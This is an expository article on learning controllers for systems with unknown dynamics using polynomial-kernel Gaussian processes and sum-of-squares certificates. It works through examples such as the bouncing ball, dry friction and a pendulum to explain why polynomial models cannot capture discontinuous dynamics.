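# Polynomial-kernel learning, discontinuous dynamics, and safety certificates by barrier functions and reachable sets

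## Dynamics that jump, kernel models and safety certificates

Control engineers usually design a controller for a robot arm, an aircraft or a heating plant from a mathematical model, a set of differential equations that describes how the system changes over time. They also use the model to prove that the controlled system behaves as intended, for instance that the arm comes to rest where it should. Part of the model is often missing, because friction, air resistance and contact with other objects are hard to derive from first principles. One line of research fits the missing part to measurements and then looks for a proof that accounts for the error in the fitted model.

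In *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020) model the unknown part of a system's dynamics with polynomials so that a computer can search for a controller and a proof of stability together. The search uses sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The researchers note in their conclusion that the method cannot learn dynamics with discrete transitions or discontinuities. This excludes walking robots, grippers, relays and anything else that collides, sticks or switches. They also suggest adding two kinds of guarantee, barrier certificates and reachable sets.

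### States, inputs and controllers

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, fixes its future. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. The input u is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor torque. Devonport and colleagues write the rate of change of the state, ẋ, as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x).

Here f is the known motion without any input, g is the known effect of the input, and w is the unknown term, which has to come from data. The right-hand side assigns a rate of change to every state, so it is called a vector field. A feedback controller is a function κ that maps each state to an input, u = κ(x). Substituting κ(x) for u gives ẋ = f(x) + g(x)κ(x) + w(x), which has no free input. This combination of system and controller is called the closed loop.

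A learned controller is one whose formula depends on data. In robotics it is typically a deep neural network. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list the familiar complaints that such networks are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training, and can be fooled by adversarial inputs. The controller of Devonport and colleagues is much simpler, a polynomial that the computer recalculates as the model of w improves. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, call this approach indirect because it first fits a model and then applies model-based tools to it. A direct method goes from the recorded data to the controller or the proof without a model. They see the weakness of the indirect approach as the mismatch between the fitted model and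 the true system, which remains difficult to quantify.

The proofs concern two properties, stability and safety. An equilibrium is a state at which the vector field is zero, so a system placed there stays there. Stability here means that the state returns to the equilibrium after a disturbance. Safety means that the state never enters a given set of bad states. Neither property implies the other. A lift that overshoots its floor by half a metre before settling is stable, but it is unsafe if the shaft ends 30 centimetres above that floor. A car that circles a track forever without leaving it is safe but never settles.

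Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, define safety exactly for discrete-time systems. Given a safety region S, a starting state is T-step safe if the state is in S at the start and after each of the next T steps. A bounded state can still be outside S, and they remark that several methods for learning to stabilise a system keep its state bounded but impose no explicit safety constraint.

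### The bouncing ball as a hybrid system

The standard example of a system that jumps is a ball falling on a hard floor. Its state is the height z and the upward velocity v. In flight,

ż = v and v̇ = −9.81,

in metres and seconds, and at an impact v becomes −0.8v while z stays as it is. The ball has no input, so it is its own closed loop.

This is a hybrid system, which flows continuously until a condition holds and then changes abruptly. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015) builds such systems from transitions and a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations. Each transition has a guard, the condition that triggers it, and a reset, the map that gives the state just after it. The ball has one mode and one transition, whose guard is z = 0 with v ≤ 0 and whose reset takes (z, v) to (z, −0.8v). The guard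 needs the condition on v because the height is still zero just after a bounce, so the same impact would otherwise trigger the transition again at once. A thermostat that switches the cooling on at 25 degrees and off at 22 needs two modes, since at 23 degrees the cooling could be on or off.

Notation varies considerably. *The hybrid matching of Hurwitz systems* (2025) repeats an older warning that several scientific communities have their own approaches to the subject and that a single definition would be too restrictive. *Conley Index Theory for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a flow, a guard set and a reset map, much as here. *Solutions and Reachable Sets of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes the ball with a flow map on z ≥ 0 and a jump map on z = 0, v ≤ 0, and observes that each map is continuous on its own set. The abrupt changes come only from switching between the maps,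 so there is reason to hope that a model that keeps them separate could learn both.

Released from 0.459 metres, the ball falls for 0.306 seconds and hits the floor at −3 m/s. It rebounds at +2.4 m/s, climbs to 0.294 metres, and lands 0.489 seconds after the first impact at −2.4 m/s, then rebounds at 1.92 m/s. Each flight between bounces lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before. Krishna and Trivedi sum the series to show that if the first fall takes t₁ and the ball keeps a fraction c of its speed at each bounce, the whole run takes t₁(1 + c)/(1 − c). For c = 0.8 that is nine times the first fall, or 2.75 seconds. A run like this, with infinitely many impacts in a finite time, is called a Zeno run. No physical ball performs one, and Krishna and Trivedi warn that Zeno runs often make hybrid models difficult to analyse.

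They come from the idealisation. *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that the model neglects the ball's compression and treats its exchange of energy with the ground as instantaneous. According to *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025), such models are most accurate when the ball is rigid and its deformation is negligible.

The impact also breaks a bound that engineers rely on when they simulate differential equations. If the vector field is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its values at two states differ by at most a constant K times the distance between those states, then the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor e^(Kt) after time t. Suppose two balls are released together, one a millimetre above the other. For about a third of a millisecond after the lower ball hits the floor, it is rising at 2.4 m/s while the other is still falling at 3 m/s.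 Releasing the balls from closer heights shortens this interval but does not reduce the 5.4 m/s difference in velocity.

### A kink, a jump in the vector field, a jump in the state

The degree of non-smoothness in a system matters for learning. Leine and van Campen (2006), in *Bifurcation phenomena in non-smooth dynamical systems*, distinguish three kinds of system: those whose right-hand side is continuous but not differentiable, those whose right-hand side is discontinuous but whose state moves continuously, and those whose state jumps. Nurkanović, in *Introduction to nonsmooth differential equations and hybrid systems*, uses the same division.

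The mildest departure from smoothness is a kink, where the function is continuous but its slope changes abruptly, as in Nurkanović's example ẋ = 1 + |x|. Input saturation also produces a kink. In the pendulum on which Devonport and colleagues test their method, the motor torque follows the command up to a fixed limit and then stays there, so the slope of torque against command drops from one to zero. Their polynomial method handles this example, so it can work on some non-smooth dynamics.

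A jump in the vector field is a different matter. Cortés (2009), in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, gives the thermostat as an instance: the controller is a discontinuous function of the room temperature, so the rate at which the room warms or cools changes at once while the temperature itself does not. His other example is a brick on a ramp with dry friction. The friction force has constant size and always opposes the motion, so the brick's downhill velocity v obeys

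v̇ = 9.81 sin θ − 9.81 ν cos θ · sign(v),

where θ is the slope of the ramp, ν is the coefficient of friction, and sign(v) is 1, 0 or −1. Take a slope of 20 degrees and ν = 0.5. A brick sliding down has v̇ = −1.25 m/s², a brick pushed uphill has v̇ = +7.96 m/s², and the vector field jumps by 9.2 m/s² at v = 0.

The brick slows down in both directions, and in practice it stops and stays put. But the equation has no ordinary solution that does this, because at v = 0 the friction term vanishes and the formula gives v̇ = 3.36 instead of zero. Cortés uses Filippov's wider notion of solution, which replaces the single value at the discontinuity with a set of values built from the vector field nearby. Here the set is the interval from −1.25 to 7.96, which contains zero, so the brick can stay at rest.

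With the ball, the state itself jumps. In flight its vector field is (v, −9.81), which a polynomial of degree one represents exactly. The discontinuity is in the reset at impact, which the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x) does not include. As long as w is bounded, the solution of that equation is continuous, so the velocity cannot go from −3 to +2.4 without passing through the values between. An impact is therefore a problem for the equation itself, before any kernel is chosen. The phrase "discrete transitions or discontinuities" in the conclusion of Devonport and colleagues covers two different obstacles, a w with a step in it and a change of state that no w describes.

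A system's class depends partly on the modeller. In *Bifurcations in Nonlinear Discontinuous Systems*, Leine, van Campen and van de Vrande classify a purely elastic one-sided support as a kink, one with damping as well as a jump in the vector field, and an impact with velocity reversal as a jump in the state. A floor can fall into any of these classes, depending on how much of its compression the model includes.

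### What an impact does to the training data

Devonport and colleagues' method learns w from pairs of a state and its rate of change. Sensors seldom measure the rate directly, so it is usually approximated by a finite difference, the change between two successive states divided by the time h between them. Subtracting the known part f(x) + g(x)u leaves a label for w(x), the value that the model should reproduce. Where the trajectory is smooth and the measurements are exact, the finite difference approaches the true rate as h shrinks. Devonport and colleagues assume that the remaining error is noise below a fixed bound σₙ.

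Suppose a sampling interval of length h contains the impact at −3 m/s, which changes the velocity by 5.4 m/s. The finite difference then gives an acceleration of 5.4/h − 9.81 m/s², which is about 530 m/s² for h = 10 milliseconds and 5,390 m/s² for h = 1 millisecond. The true acceleration just before and just after the impact is −9.81 m/s². A faster sensor therefore makes the label worse, and the label does not converge as h shrinks.

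The error stays bounded for milder kinds of non-smoothness. If the brick is pushed uphill and comes to rest within a sampling interval, the finite-difference label is a weighted average of 7.96 and 0, so its error is at most the size of the jump, however fine the sampling. At a kink, the label converges to the right value as the sampling gets finer.

The noise assumption might hold if h is fixed, but at 10 milliseconds the bound on the noise is about 540, which is 55 times the acceleration due to gravity, the quantity the model is supposed to learn. By comparison, Devonport and colleagues set the noise variance in their pendulum example to 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1. Corrupted labels also stop being rare, because from the nineteenth bounce on, each flight of the ball lasts less than 10 milliseconds and a single interval can contain several impacts.

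Deleting the outliers leads to a worse failure. The remaining labels all equal −9.81, so the learned model fits them perfectly but does not include the floor. A tenth of a second after the impact, it predicts that the ball is 35 centimetres below ground, while the real ball is 19 centimetres above it. The cleaned data would not reveal this error, because every remaining label agrees with the model.

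A real ball deforms, so its acceleration is finite. If the contact lasts 5 milliseconds, the average acceleration during contact is 1,080 m/s², and labels taken at intervals much shorter than 5 milliseconds converge. The model has to represent accelerations of that size within the few millimetres of compression and −9.81 m/s² everywhere else, which is nearly as hard for a smooth function as representing a true jump.

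### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how strongly the values of an unknown function at two points x and y are tied together. A Gaussian process (GP) turns this into a probability distribution over functions. Before any data, Devonport and colleagues give the unknown function mean zero at every point, and k(x, y) is the covariance of its values at x and y. Data then narrow the distribution. Given N states xᵢ with labels yᵢ, let K be the N × N matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), let kₓ be the vector with entries k(x, xᵢ), let y be the vector of labels and σₙ² the noise variance. The updated, or posterior, distribution has mean and variance

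m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ kₓ.

(Devonport and colleagues write σₙ in these formulas, but their algorithm lists σₙ² as the noise parameter.) The mean m(x) is the prediction, and the standard deviation σ(x) is its stated uncertainty.

The mean m(x) is a weighted sum of the functions k(x, xᵢ), one for each data point, so if k is a polynomial in x, m is too. The variance depends on the inputs xᵢ but not on their labels. With the kernel and noise level fixed, an impact label of 540 therefore pulls the mean towards it but leaves σ(x) exactly as it would be for a label of −9.81.

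As a one-dimensional example, let x be the velocity of a cart and let the unknown term be a drag of −0.5x. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, labels −0.5 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 2, and σₙ² = 0.01, the formulas give m(x) = −0.499x and σ(x) = 0.045|x|. At x = 3, where there are no data, the prediction is −1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.13, down from 3 before the two measurements.

So two measurements at low speed nearly determine the function at every speed, because the kernel xy allows only straight lines through the origin, and one good measurement away from the origin fixes such a line. The stated uncertainty would be just as small even if drag were proportional to the square of the speed.

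The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel makes this notion of admitted functions precise. It is the set of functions that the kernel generates, namely the weighted sums of functions k(x, xᵢ) and their limits, and it comes with a norm that measures how irregular each function is. For k(x, y) = xy it contains the lines ax, and the norm of a line is |a|. Adding higher powers enlarges it. The kernel

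k(x, y) = α₁² xy + α₂² (xy)² + α₃² (xy)³

generates the cubics ax + bx² + cx³, and the squared norm of such a cubic is a²/α₁² + b²/α₂² + c²/α₃². A small α₂ makes a quadratic term expensive, so the model uses one only if the data insist on it. Devonport and colleagues use the many-dimensional version of this kernel, and they leave out the constant term on purpose: every function in the space is then zero at the origin, where they assume a known equilibrium. However high the degree, all the functions in such a space are polynomials, and none of them has a step.

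### Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and reachable sets

Engineers rarely solve the equations of a closed loop to show that it is stable. They look instead for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. The last condition needs no solution of the equations, because the chain rule gives the rate of change of V directly from the vector field:

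∂V/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)κ(x) + w(x)) < 0.

If this inequality holds at every state other than the equilibrium in a bounded region of the form V(x) ≤ γ, every trajectory that starts in the region stays there and converges to the equilibrium. The region therefore lies inside the region of attraction (ROA), the set of starting states from which the system returns to the equilibrium.

For ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², the rate of change of V is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. Every region x² ≤ γ with γ < 1 therefore lies in the region of attraction (ROA) of the origin. As γ approaches 1, these regions approach the true ROA, which is the open interval from −1 to 1. The points x = ±1 are equilibria, and |x| grows without bound from any starting point beyond them.

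The bouncing ball shows that the test depends on the absence of jumps. An obvious candidate for V is the ball's energy per unit of mass, v²/2 + 9.81z. This energy is constant in flight, so the strict inequality fails everywhere, yet the ball still comes to rest because it loses energy at the impacts. Each impact multiplies the energy by 0.64, so the first reduces it from 4.5 to 2.88. If the floor were replaced by a pinball bumper that returned the ball at 1.2 times its incoming speed, the energy would grow by 44 per cent at every bounce, but the chain rule would still give a rate of change of zero. A condition on the vector field alone therefore cannot distinguish a ball that settles from one that bounces higher each time.

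The ball's equations of flight also violate Devonport and colleagues' requirement that f and w be zero at the equilibrium. When the ball lies still on the floor at the end of the run, its vector field is (0, −9.81), because the equations leave out the floor that holds it up.

A barrier certificate, one of two other tools for safety, is a function B of the state that is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. It must also satisfy inequalities that prevent B from going from zero or below to a positive value along any trajectory. For nonlinear systems, these conditions are typically sufficient for safety but not necessary, so, as Samari and colleagues point out, failure to find a certificate does not show whether the system is safe.

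A reachable set is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time, or up to that time, from a given set of starting states. Engineers can seldom compute it exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that provably contains it. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one.

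## How polynomial-kernel safe learning works

Devonport and colleagues learn the unknown term w over repeated runs. They start with a prior Gaussian process (GP) model that contains what an engineer already knows about w. From this model they find a first controller and a first certified region, a set of states that provably lies inside the region of attraction (ROA). The system then moves around inside this region and collects data. The data reduce the uncertainty about w, and a new search finds a new controller and a larger certified region. Each run can therefore go further from the equilibrium than the last while staying inside a region that has already been certified.

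### The assumptions

The method depends on four conditions. First, the known terms f and g are polynomials, since the computer can only handle polynomial inequalities. Second, the origin is an equilibrium, with f and w both zero there. Third, some polynomial q stays within a distance ε of w throughout a region around the origin. This is the condition that matters for systems that jump. Fourth, the engineer can measure w at the states the system visits, with noise below the bound σₙ.

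The third condition can hold even when w is not a polynomial. Air drag that grows with the square of the speed, w(x) = −x|x|, is not a polynomial because of the absolute value, but the cubic −0.309x − 0.718x³ stays within 0.028 of it for velocities between −1 and 1. The condition therefore holds there with ε = 0.028. A higher degree or a smaller region would reduce ε. If w has a step, neither change brings ε close to zero, which is why the method excludes discontinuities.

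### A polynomial mean and a polynomial variance

For states with several components, Devonport and colleagues use the kernel

k(x, y) = α₁²(xᵀy) + α₂²(xᵀy)² + … + αₚ²(xᵀy)ᵖ,

where xᵀy is the sum of the products x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … and the weights αⱼ work as in one dimension. For a fixed data point xᵢ, k(x, xᵢ) is a polynomial in x of degree p, so the posterior mean m(x) is a polynomial of degree at most p.

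The variance σ(x)² has two parts. The first, k(x, x), has degree 2p because its highest term is αₚ²(xᵀx)ᵖ. The second, kₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹kₓ, is a sum of products of pairs of degree-p polynomials, so its degree is at most 2p. The standard deviation σ(x) is generally not a polynomial, so the search for a proof uses σ(x)² instead.

With two states and p = 3, there are nine non-constant monomials: x₁, x₂, three of degree two and four of degree three. The model of each component of w therefore has nine coefficients to learn, however many measurements there are.

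The stability proof also relies on the kernel having no constant term. Near the origin, a Lyapunov function V is roughly quadratic, so its slope shrinks in proportion to |x|, as does the closed-loop vector field. Their product, the rate at which V falls, shrinks like |x|². A model error of constant size would add a term that shrinks only like |x|. Close enough to the origin, that term would exceed the decrease in V, and the proof would fail. With this kernel, σ is zero at the origin and grows at most in proportion to |x| nearby, so the error term shrinks at least as fast as the decrease in V.

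### The confidence bound

A stability proof needs a limit on how wrong the prediction can be. Devonport and colleagues use

|w(x) − m(x)| ≤ ησ(x),

which should hold at every state in the region with probability at least 1 − δ. If w has several components, each has its own inequality.

The bound comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, whose subject was how to find the maximum of an unknown function from few noisy evaluations. They consider a function h in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. The noise may have any distribution as long as it stays below σₙ and has mean zero given everything observed before. Their theorem states that the error of the GP mean stays below ησ(x), at all states and after any number of measurements at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if η after t − 1 measurements satisfies

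η² = 2‖h‖² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ).

Here ‖h‖ is the RKHS norm of h, and γₜ is the maximum information gain, the most information that t measurements could provide about the function. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σₙ²) over all choices of t measurement points. For kernels with a finite-dimensional RKHS, such as the polynomial kernel, γₜ grows only logarithmically with t.

The proof first uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the error at any x by σ(x) times the size of the error function, measured in the norm induced by the posterior covariance. This norm does not depend on x. Srinivas and colleagues then use a concentration inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accumulated noise never pushes the norm above η.

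The RKHS of a polynomial kernel contains only polynomials, so the proof by Devonport and colleagues bounds the error in q but does not cover the remaining gap ε between q and w.

The formula gives large values of η. With γₜ = 1, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone makes η about 211. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, prove tighter intervals, but researchers usually set η by hand in experiments. Devonport and colleagues choose η = 3. Three standard deviations cover 99.7 per cent of a Gaussian distribution, but that figure applies to one state at a time and only if the GP describes w correctly.

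### Sum-of-squares programming

The Lyapunov inequality has to hold at infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check it one state at a time. If the inequality involves only polynomials, checking it means showing that a polynomial is never negative. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) notes that this is NP-hard from degree four on, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. It is easier to look for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squares (SOS), which proves that it is never negative because squares are never negative.

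Cifuentes, Kahle and Parrilo (2020), in *Sums of squares in Macaulay2*, demonstrate their software on the polynomial

2x⁴ + 2x³y − 2x²y² + 5y⁴.

It is small enough to treat by hand. Let z be the vector (x², xy, y²) and write the polynomial as zᵀGz with a symmetric matrix G, known as a Gram matrix. Comparing coefficients fixes most of its entries:

G = [2, 1, a; 1, −2−2a, 0; a, 0, 5],

where semicolons separate the rows. The number a is free because x² times y² is the same monomial as xy times xy, so the term −2x²y² can be divided between two places in the matrix. If G is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every vector v, the polynomial is a sum of squares. The choice a = 0 puts −2 on the diagonal and fails. The choice a = −2 works, and it gives

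2(x² + ½xy − y²)² + (3/2)(xy + ⅔y²)² + (7/3)y⁴.

A computer finds a sum-of-squares decomposition by semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that looks for a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy linear equations. According to *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares* (2021), a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when such a matrix exists. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound* (2012) explains that the solver can also find unknown coefficients in the polynomial, provided that they enter the expression affinely, without being multiplied by one another. The method can therefore search for polynomials as well as check them, and the main application of this search is finding the coefficients of a Lyapunov function.

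Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. It is nonnegative because the arithmetic mean of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is never below their geometric mean, x²y². Hilbert proved that being nonnegative and being a sum of squares are equivalent only for polynomials in one variable, for quadratics, and for polynomials of degree four in two variables. A failed search for a sum-of-squares decomposition therefore does not show that the inequality is false. The manual *SOSTOOLS Version 4.00 Sum of Squares Optimization Toolbox for MATLAB* (2013) reports that in many practical cases, replacing nonnegativity with the sum-of-squares condition loses nothing.

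Matrix size and numerical precision are two further limits. For n variables and degree 2d, the Gram matrix has (n+d)!/(n! d!) rows. At degree six, that is 10 rows for two variables, 286 for ten and 1,771 for twenty. Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so their certificates satisfy the equations only approximately, as *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) warns. A strict proof needs an extra step to make the result exact.

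### From the Lyapunov condition to a search

Let d stand for the unknown error w(x) − m(x). The closed loop then obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)κ(x) + m(x) + d, and the proof has to work for every error the confidence bound allows:

∂V/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)κ(x) + m(x) + d) < 0 for all x ≠ 0 with V(x) ≤ γ and all d with |d| ≤ ησ(x).

The restriction on d becomes polynomial after squaring: d² ≤ η²σ(x)². This step needs the polynomial variance. What remains is an inequality that has to hold only where two other inequalities hold, and multipliers deal with that. For a single error term, the solver looks for polynomials s₁ and s₂, both sums of squares, such that

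−∂V/∂x · (f + gκ + m + d) − s₁(γ − V) − s₂(η²σ² − d²)

is also a sum of squares in x and d together. At any state in the region and for any permitted error, both brackets are at least zero, so V cannot increase. Parrilo, in *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems*, developed certificates of this kind for polynomial inequalities in general.

A one-dimensional example can be worked out completely. Let

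ẋ = −x + x³ + u + w(x),

where the true w is a drag of −0.5x that the engineer does not know. Take the kernel k(x, y) = xy, η = 3, the controller u = −2.5x and V = x². Before any data m is zero and σ(x) = |x|, so d can lie anywhere between −3|x| and 3|x|. With γ = ½, s₁ = 2x² and s₂ = ⅓, the expression above becomes

7x² − 2x⁴ − 2xd − 2x²(½ − x²) − ⅓(9x² − d²) = ⅓(3x − d)².

This is a single square, and it proves that every trajectory starting with |x| < 0.71 converges to the origin. The data-free model has no term that makes w a drag rather than a push, so the proof also covers w = +3x.

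In the general case, V and κ are also unknown, so the condition contains products of unknowns. If V = ax² and κ(x) = −Kx, the rate of change of V contains −2aKx², which is not affine in a and K. The product s₁V is not affine in the unknowns either. Devonport and colleagues therefore alternate between two sets of variables. With V fixed, the condition is affine in the controller and the multipliers for any given γ, so the solver can find them and test how large γ can be. With the controller and multipliers fixed, the condition is affine in V, and the solver looks for a better V. Each step is a convex problem, and the previous solution remains feasible. The alternation can still stop at a suboptimal pair, and the result depends on the initial V.

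If the confidence bound holds, the true error is one of the values of d that the proof covers. The controller then stabilises the real system throughout the certified region, with the probability that the bound provides.

### Exploration inside the certified region

A controller that only returns the system to the equilibrium produces most of its data near the origin, where σ is already small. Devonport and colleagues use a separate exploration policy that steers the system towards states with high variance. The policy chooses its input by solving a quadratic program (an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) that also keeps the state inside the certified region.

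Such a program suits the task because, at a given state, the chain rule makes the rates of change of V and σ² affine in the input u. The search for variance and the limit on V therefore take a simple form, and the program is small enough to solve repeatedly as the system moves. An admissible input always exists at the edge of the region because the certified controller makes V fall there for every permitted error. The variance does not depend on the labels, so the algorithm can compute how informative a state will be before the system reaches it.

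In the one-dimensional example, suppose that exploration yields exact measurements at x = 0.3 and x = 0.6, both inside the earlier certified region |x| < 0.71, while the model assumes a noise variance of 0.01. The mean becomes −0.489x, and σ(x) falls from |x| to 0.147|x|. The same controller and V now certify all |x| < 1.88. The true region of attraction ends at |x| = 2, where x³ balances the combined pull of −4x. Because the drag happens to fit the kernel, two measurements at small x extend the certified range to more than three times the largest x that the system visited.

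### The pendulum experiment

Devonport and colleagues test the whole method on a pendulum whose motor saturates, using a kernel of degree three and η = 3. For a pendulum released from rest, the certified region initially contains starting angles within about ±4.5 degrees. After a single exploration run that starts 3 degrees from the equilibrium, this range grows to about ±16.5 degrees, 3.7 times as wide.

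The result shows that the loop works from start to finish, but a pendulum is especially well suited to polynomials. Gravity acts on it through the sine of the angle θ, and up to 16.5 degrees the cubic θ − θ³/6 (in radians) differs from sin θ by less than 0.00002. The third assumption therefore holds almost exactly for gravity. One run on a system with two states also does not show how the gain depends on the starting point, the noise or the number of states.

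### What the polynomial kernel makes possible

Researchers had already combined GPs with Lyapunov functions before 2020. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) take both the controller and V as given, and only the level γ grows as data arrive. They check the inequality on a grid of states, requiring the upper confidence limit for the rate of change of V to be below −Lτ at each grid point, where τ is the grid spacing and L is a Lipschitz constant of that rate. The margin Lτ covers the states between the grid points.

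The test is a simulated inverted pendulum that cannot recover from angles beyond 30 degrees because its torque is limited. The engineer's model has no friction and a mass 0.05 kilograms below the true 0.15. A safe region computed from this model alone includes states from which the real pendulum falls. After 100 measurements, the learned region lies inside the true one and is smaller partly because of the margin.

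In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the controller change as well. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the region grows as the network improves. Their theory still assumes a given V and an initial controller that stabilises the system near the origin. In the experiment, again on a simulated inverted pendulum, they use the reinforcement learning estimate of the total future cost from each state as V.

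If V is chosen in advance, data can change only the size of the certified region, not its shape. If V is quadratic in two variables, for example, the region is an ellipse with a fixed ratio of axes, and it can't grow once its edge touches a bad state, even if there is safe space elsewhere. Devonport and colleagues search for V together with the controller, so the shape can adapt to the data.

Polynomials also avoid the need for a grid over the states. With 1,000 points per axis, a grid has a million points for two states and 10¹⁸ for six. A sum-of-squares condition of degree six in six states needs a Gram matrix with 84 rows, or 455 if w adds six error variables. Polynomials are therefore more practical for systems of moderate size, though the matrix grows quickly with the degree.

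The sum-of-squares search requires polynomials, so the polynomial kernel allows a narrower choice of models than the 2016 method. That method accepts any bounded, continuously differentiable kernel, and the experiment uses one based on the Matérn kernel, a common choice that generates far more functions than polynomials of degree three.

A richer smooth kernel would still not cover systems with discontinuous dynamics. The 2016 theory requires w to be smooth enough for the margin Lτ to exist. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume Lipschitz-continuous dynamics because a slight change to the controller can drastically change how a discontinuous system behaves. Measurements at one state then imply little about neighbouring states, and a learner that has to stay safe cannot visit those states to find out.

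After stating this limit in their conclusion, Devonport and colleagues propose extending the method to a wider class of dynamics and to other kinds of certificate. Other certificates are the easier extension. When the model is polynomial, a barrier certificate also consists of polynomial inequalities, so the same solver can search for one, as later polynomial methods do. Covering a wider class of dynamics means giving up the kernel that makes the mean and variance polynomial.

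## Why polynomials cannot approximate a jump

Every function in the space of the polynomial kernel is a polynomial and therefore continuous. So if the unknown term w jumps by J at a state c, the error of any polynomial q, whatever its degree, exceeds J/2 or comes arbitrarily close to it near c.

For the proof, suppose |w(x) − q(x)| ≤ ε for all x near c, and let w tend to w₋ on one side of c and to w₊ on the other. Since q is continuous, it tends to q(c) from both sides, so |w₋ − q(c)| ≤ ε and |w₊ − q(c)| ≤ ε. Therefore J = |w₊ − w₋| ≤ 2ε.

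More data do not help, because the posterior mean m(x) is a polynomial whatever the labels are. The acceleration of the brick on the 20-degree slope jumps by 9.2 m/s² at zero velocity, so every polynomial model is wrong by at least about 4.6 m/s² at some velocity close to zero. That error is more than three times the 1.25 m/s² at which the brick decelerates when sliding down the slope.

The kernel of Devonport and colleagues can make the error larger. It has no constant term, so q(0) = 0, and if the jump is at the origin, the error is at least the larger of |w₋| and |w₊|. If the brick's whole acceleration were the unknown term, this lower bound would be 7.96 m/s² instead of 4.6 m/s².

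### Weierstrass's theorem

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval and any ε > 0, there is a polynomial that stays within ε of the function on the whole interval. Marshall Stone later extended the result to several variables, so it also applies to functions of a control system's state.

Continuity is the hypothesis that fails here, since an engineer can always choose a closed and bounded region. The hypothesis cannot be dropped, because any function that polynomials approximate uniformly to any accuracy on an interval must be continuous.

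The lower bound J/2 also cannot be improved. For example, sign(x) jumps by 2 at x = 0, and the constant polynomial q = 0 is never off by more than 1, which is the smallest worst-case error any polynomial can achieve. If a function w has a single jump at c, subtracting a step of the same size leaves a continuous function (after correcting the value at c, if necessary), which polynomials can approximate arbitrarily closely. The worst-case error for w can therefore get arbitrarily close to J/2, but not below it.

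### Accepting the error or leaving out the jump

Devonport and colleagues require that some polynomial stay within ε of w around the origin. Taken literally, this condition can hold even when w is discontinuous. The engineer sets ε slightly above J/2 and treats the jump as a bounded error.

The required ε depends on the size of the jump. On a level track with a friction coefficient of 0.01, the friction on a moving cart changes from +0.098 to −0.098 m/s² as its velocity passes through zero, so ε = 0.1 is enough. This is numerically equal to the standard deviation of the noise in the pendulum experiment. With a coefficient of 0.5, ε has to be 4.9. Learning never reduces this error, and the stability proof fails because the error does not shrink towards the equilibrium.

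The condition also applies only within the chosen region, so a region that excludes the jump can still satisfy it. Devonport and colleagues consider a function w that is analytic in a ball around the origin, meaning that a convergent power series represents it there. Taylor's theorem then gives the polynomial, and a jump outside the ball does not matter as long as the certified region stays inside the ball.

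The engineer has to know where the jump is to draw such a region. In the one-dimensional example, measurements at x = 0.3 and x = 0.6 extended the certified range to |x| < 1.88. If w changed abruptly from a drag to a strong push at x = 1, those two measurements would be the same and the method would produce the same certificate, which could be false. An engineer who knows the location can fit one polynomial on each side of the jump.

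No such region exists for a system with dry friction. The friction force jumps at zero velocity, where the system comes to rest, so every region around the equilibrium contains the jump.

### Kinks and almost-jumps

Polynomials can approximate a kink, but slowly. The standard case is |x| on [−1, 1]. According to *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (2020), de la Vallée-Poussin asked in 1908 how well polynomials can approximate it. Sergei Bernstein showed in 1914 that, for large n, the smallest possible worst-case error at degree n is close to β/n, where β is a constant. Stahl, in *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α on [0,1]*, gives β as 0.28016.

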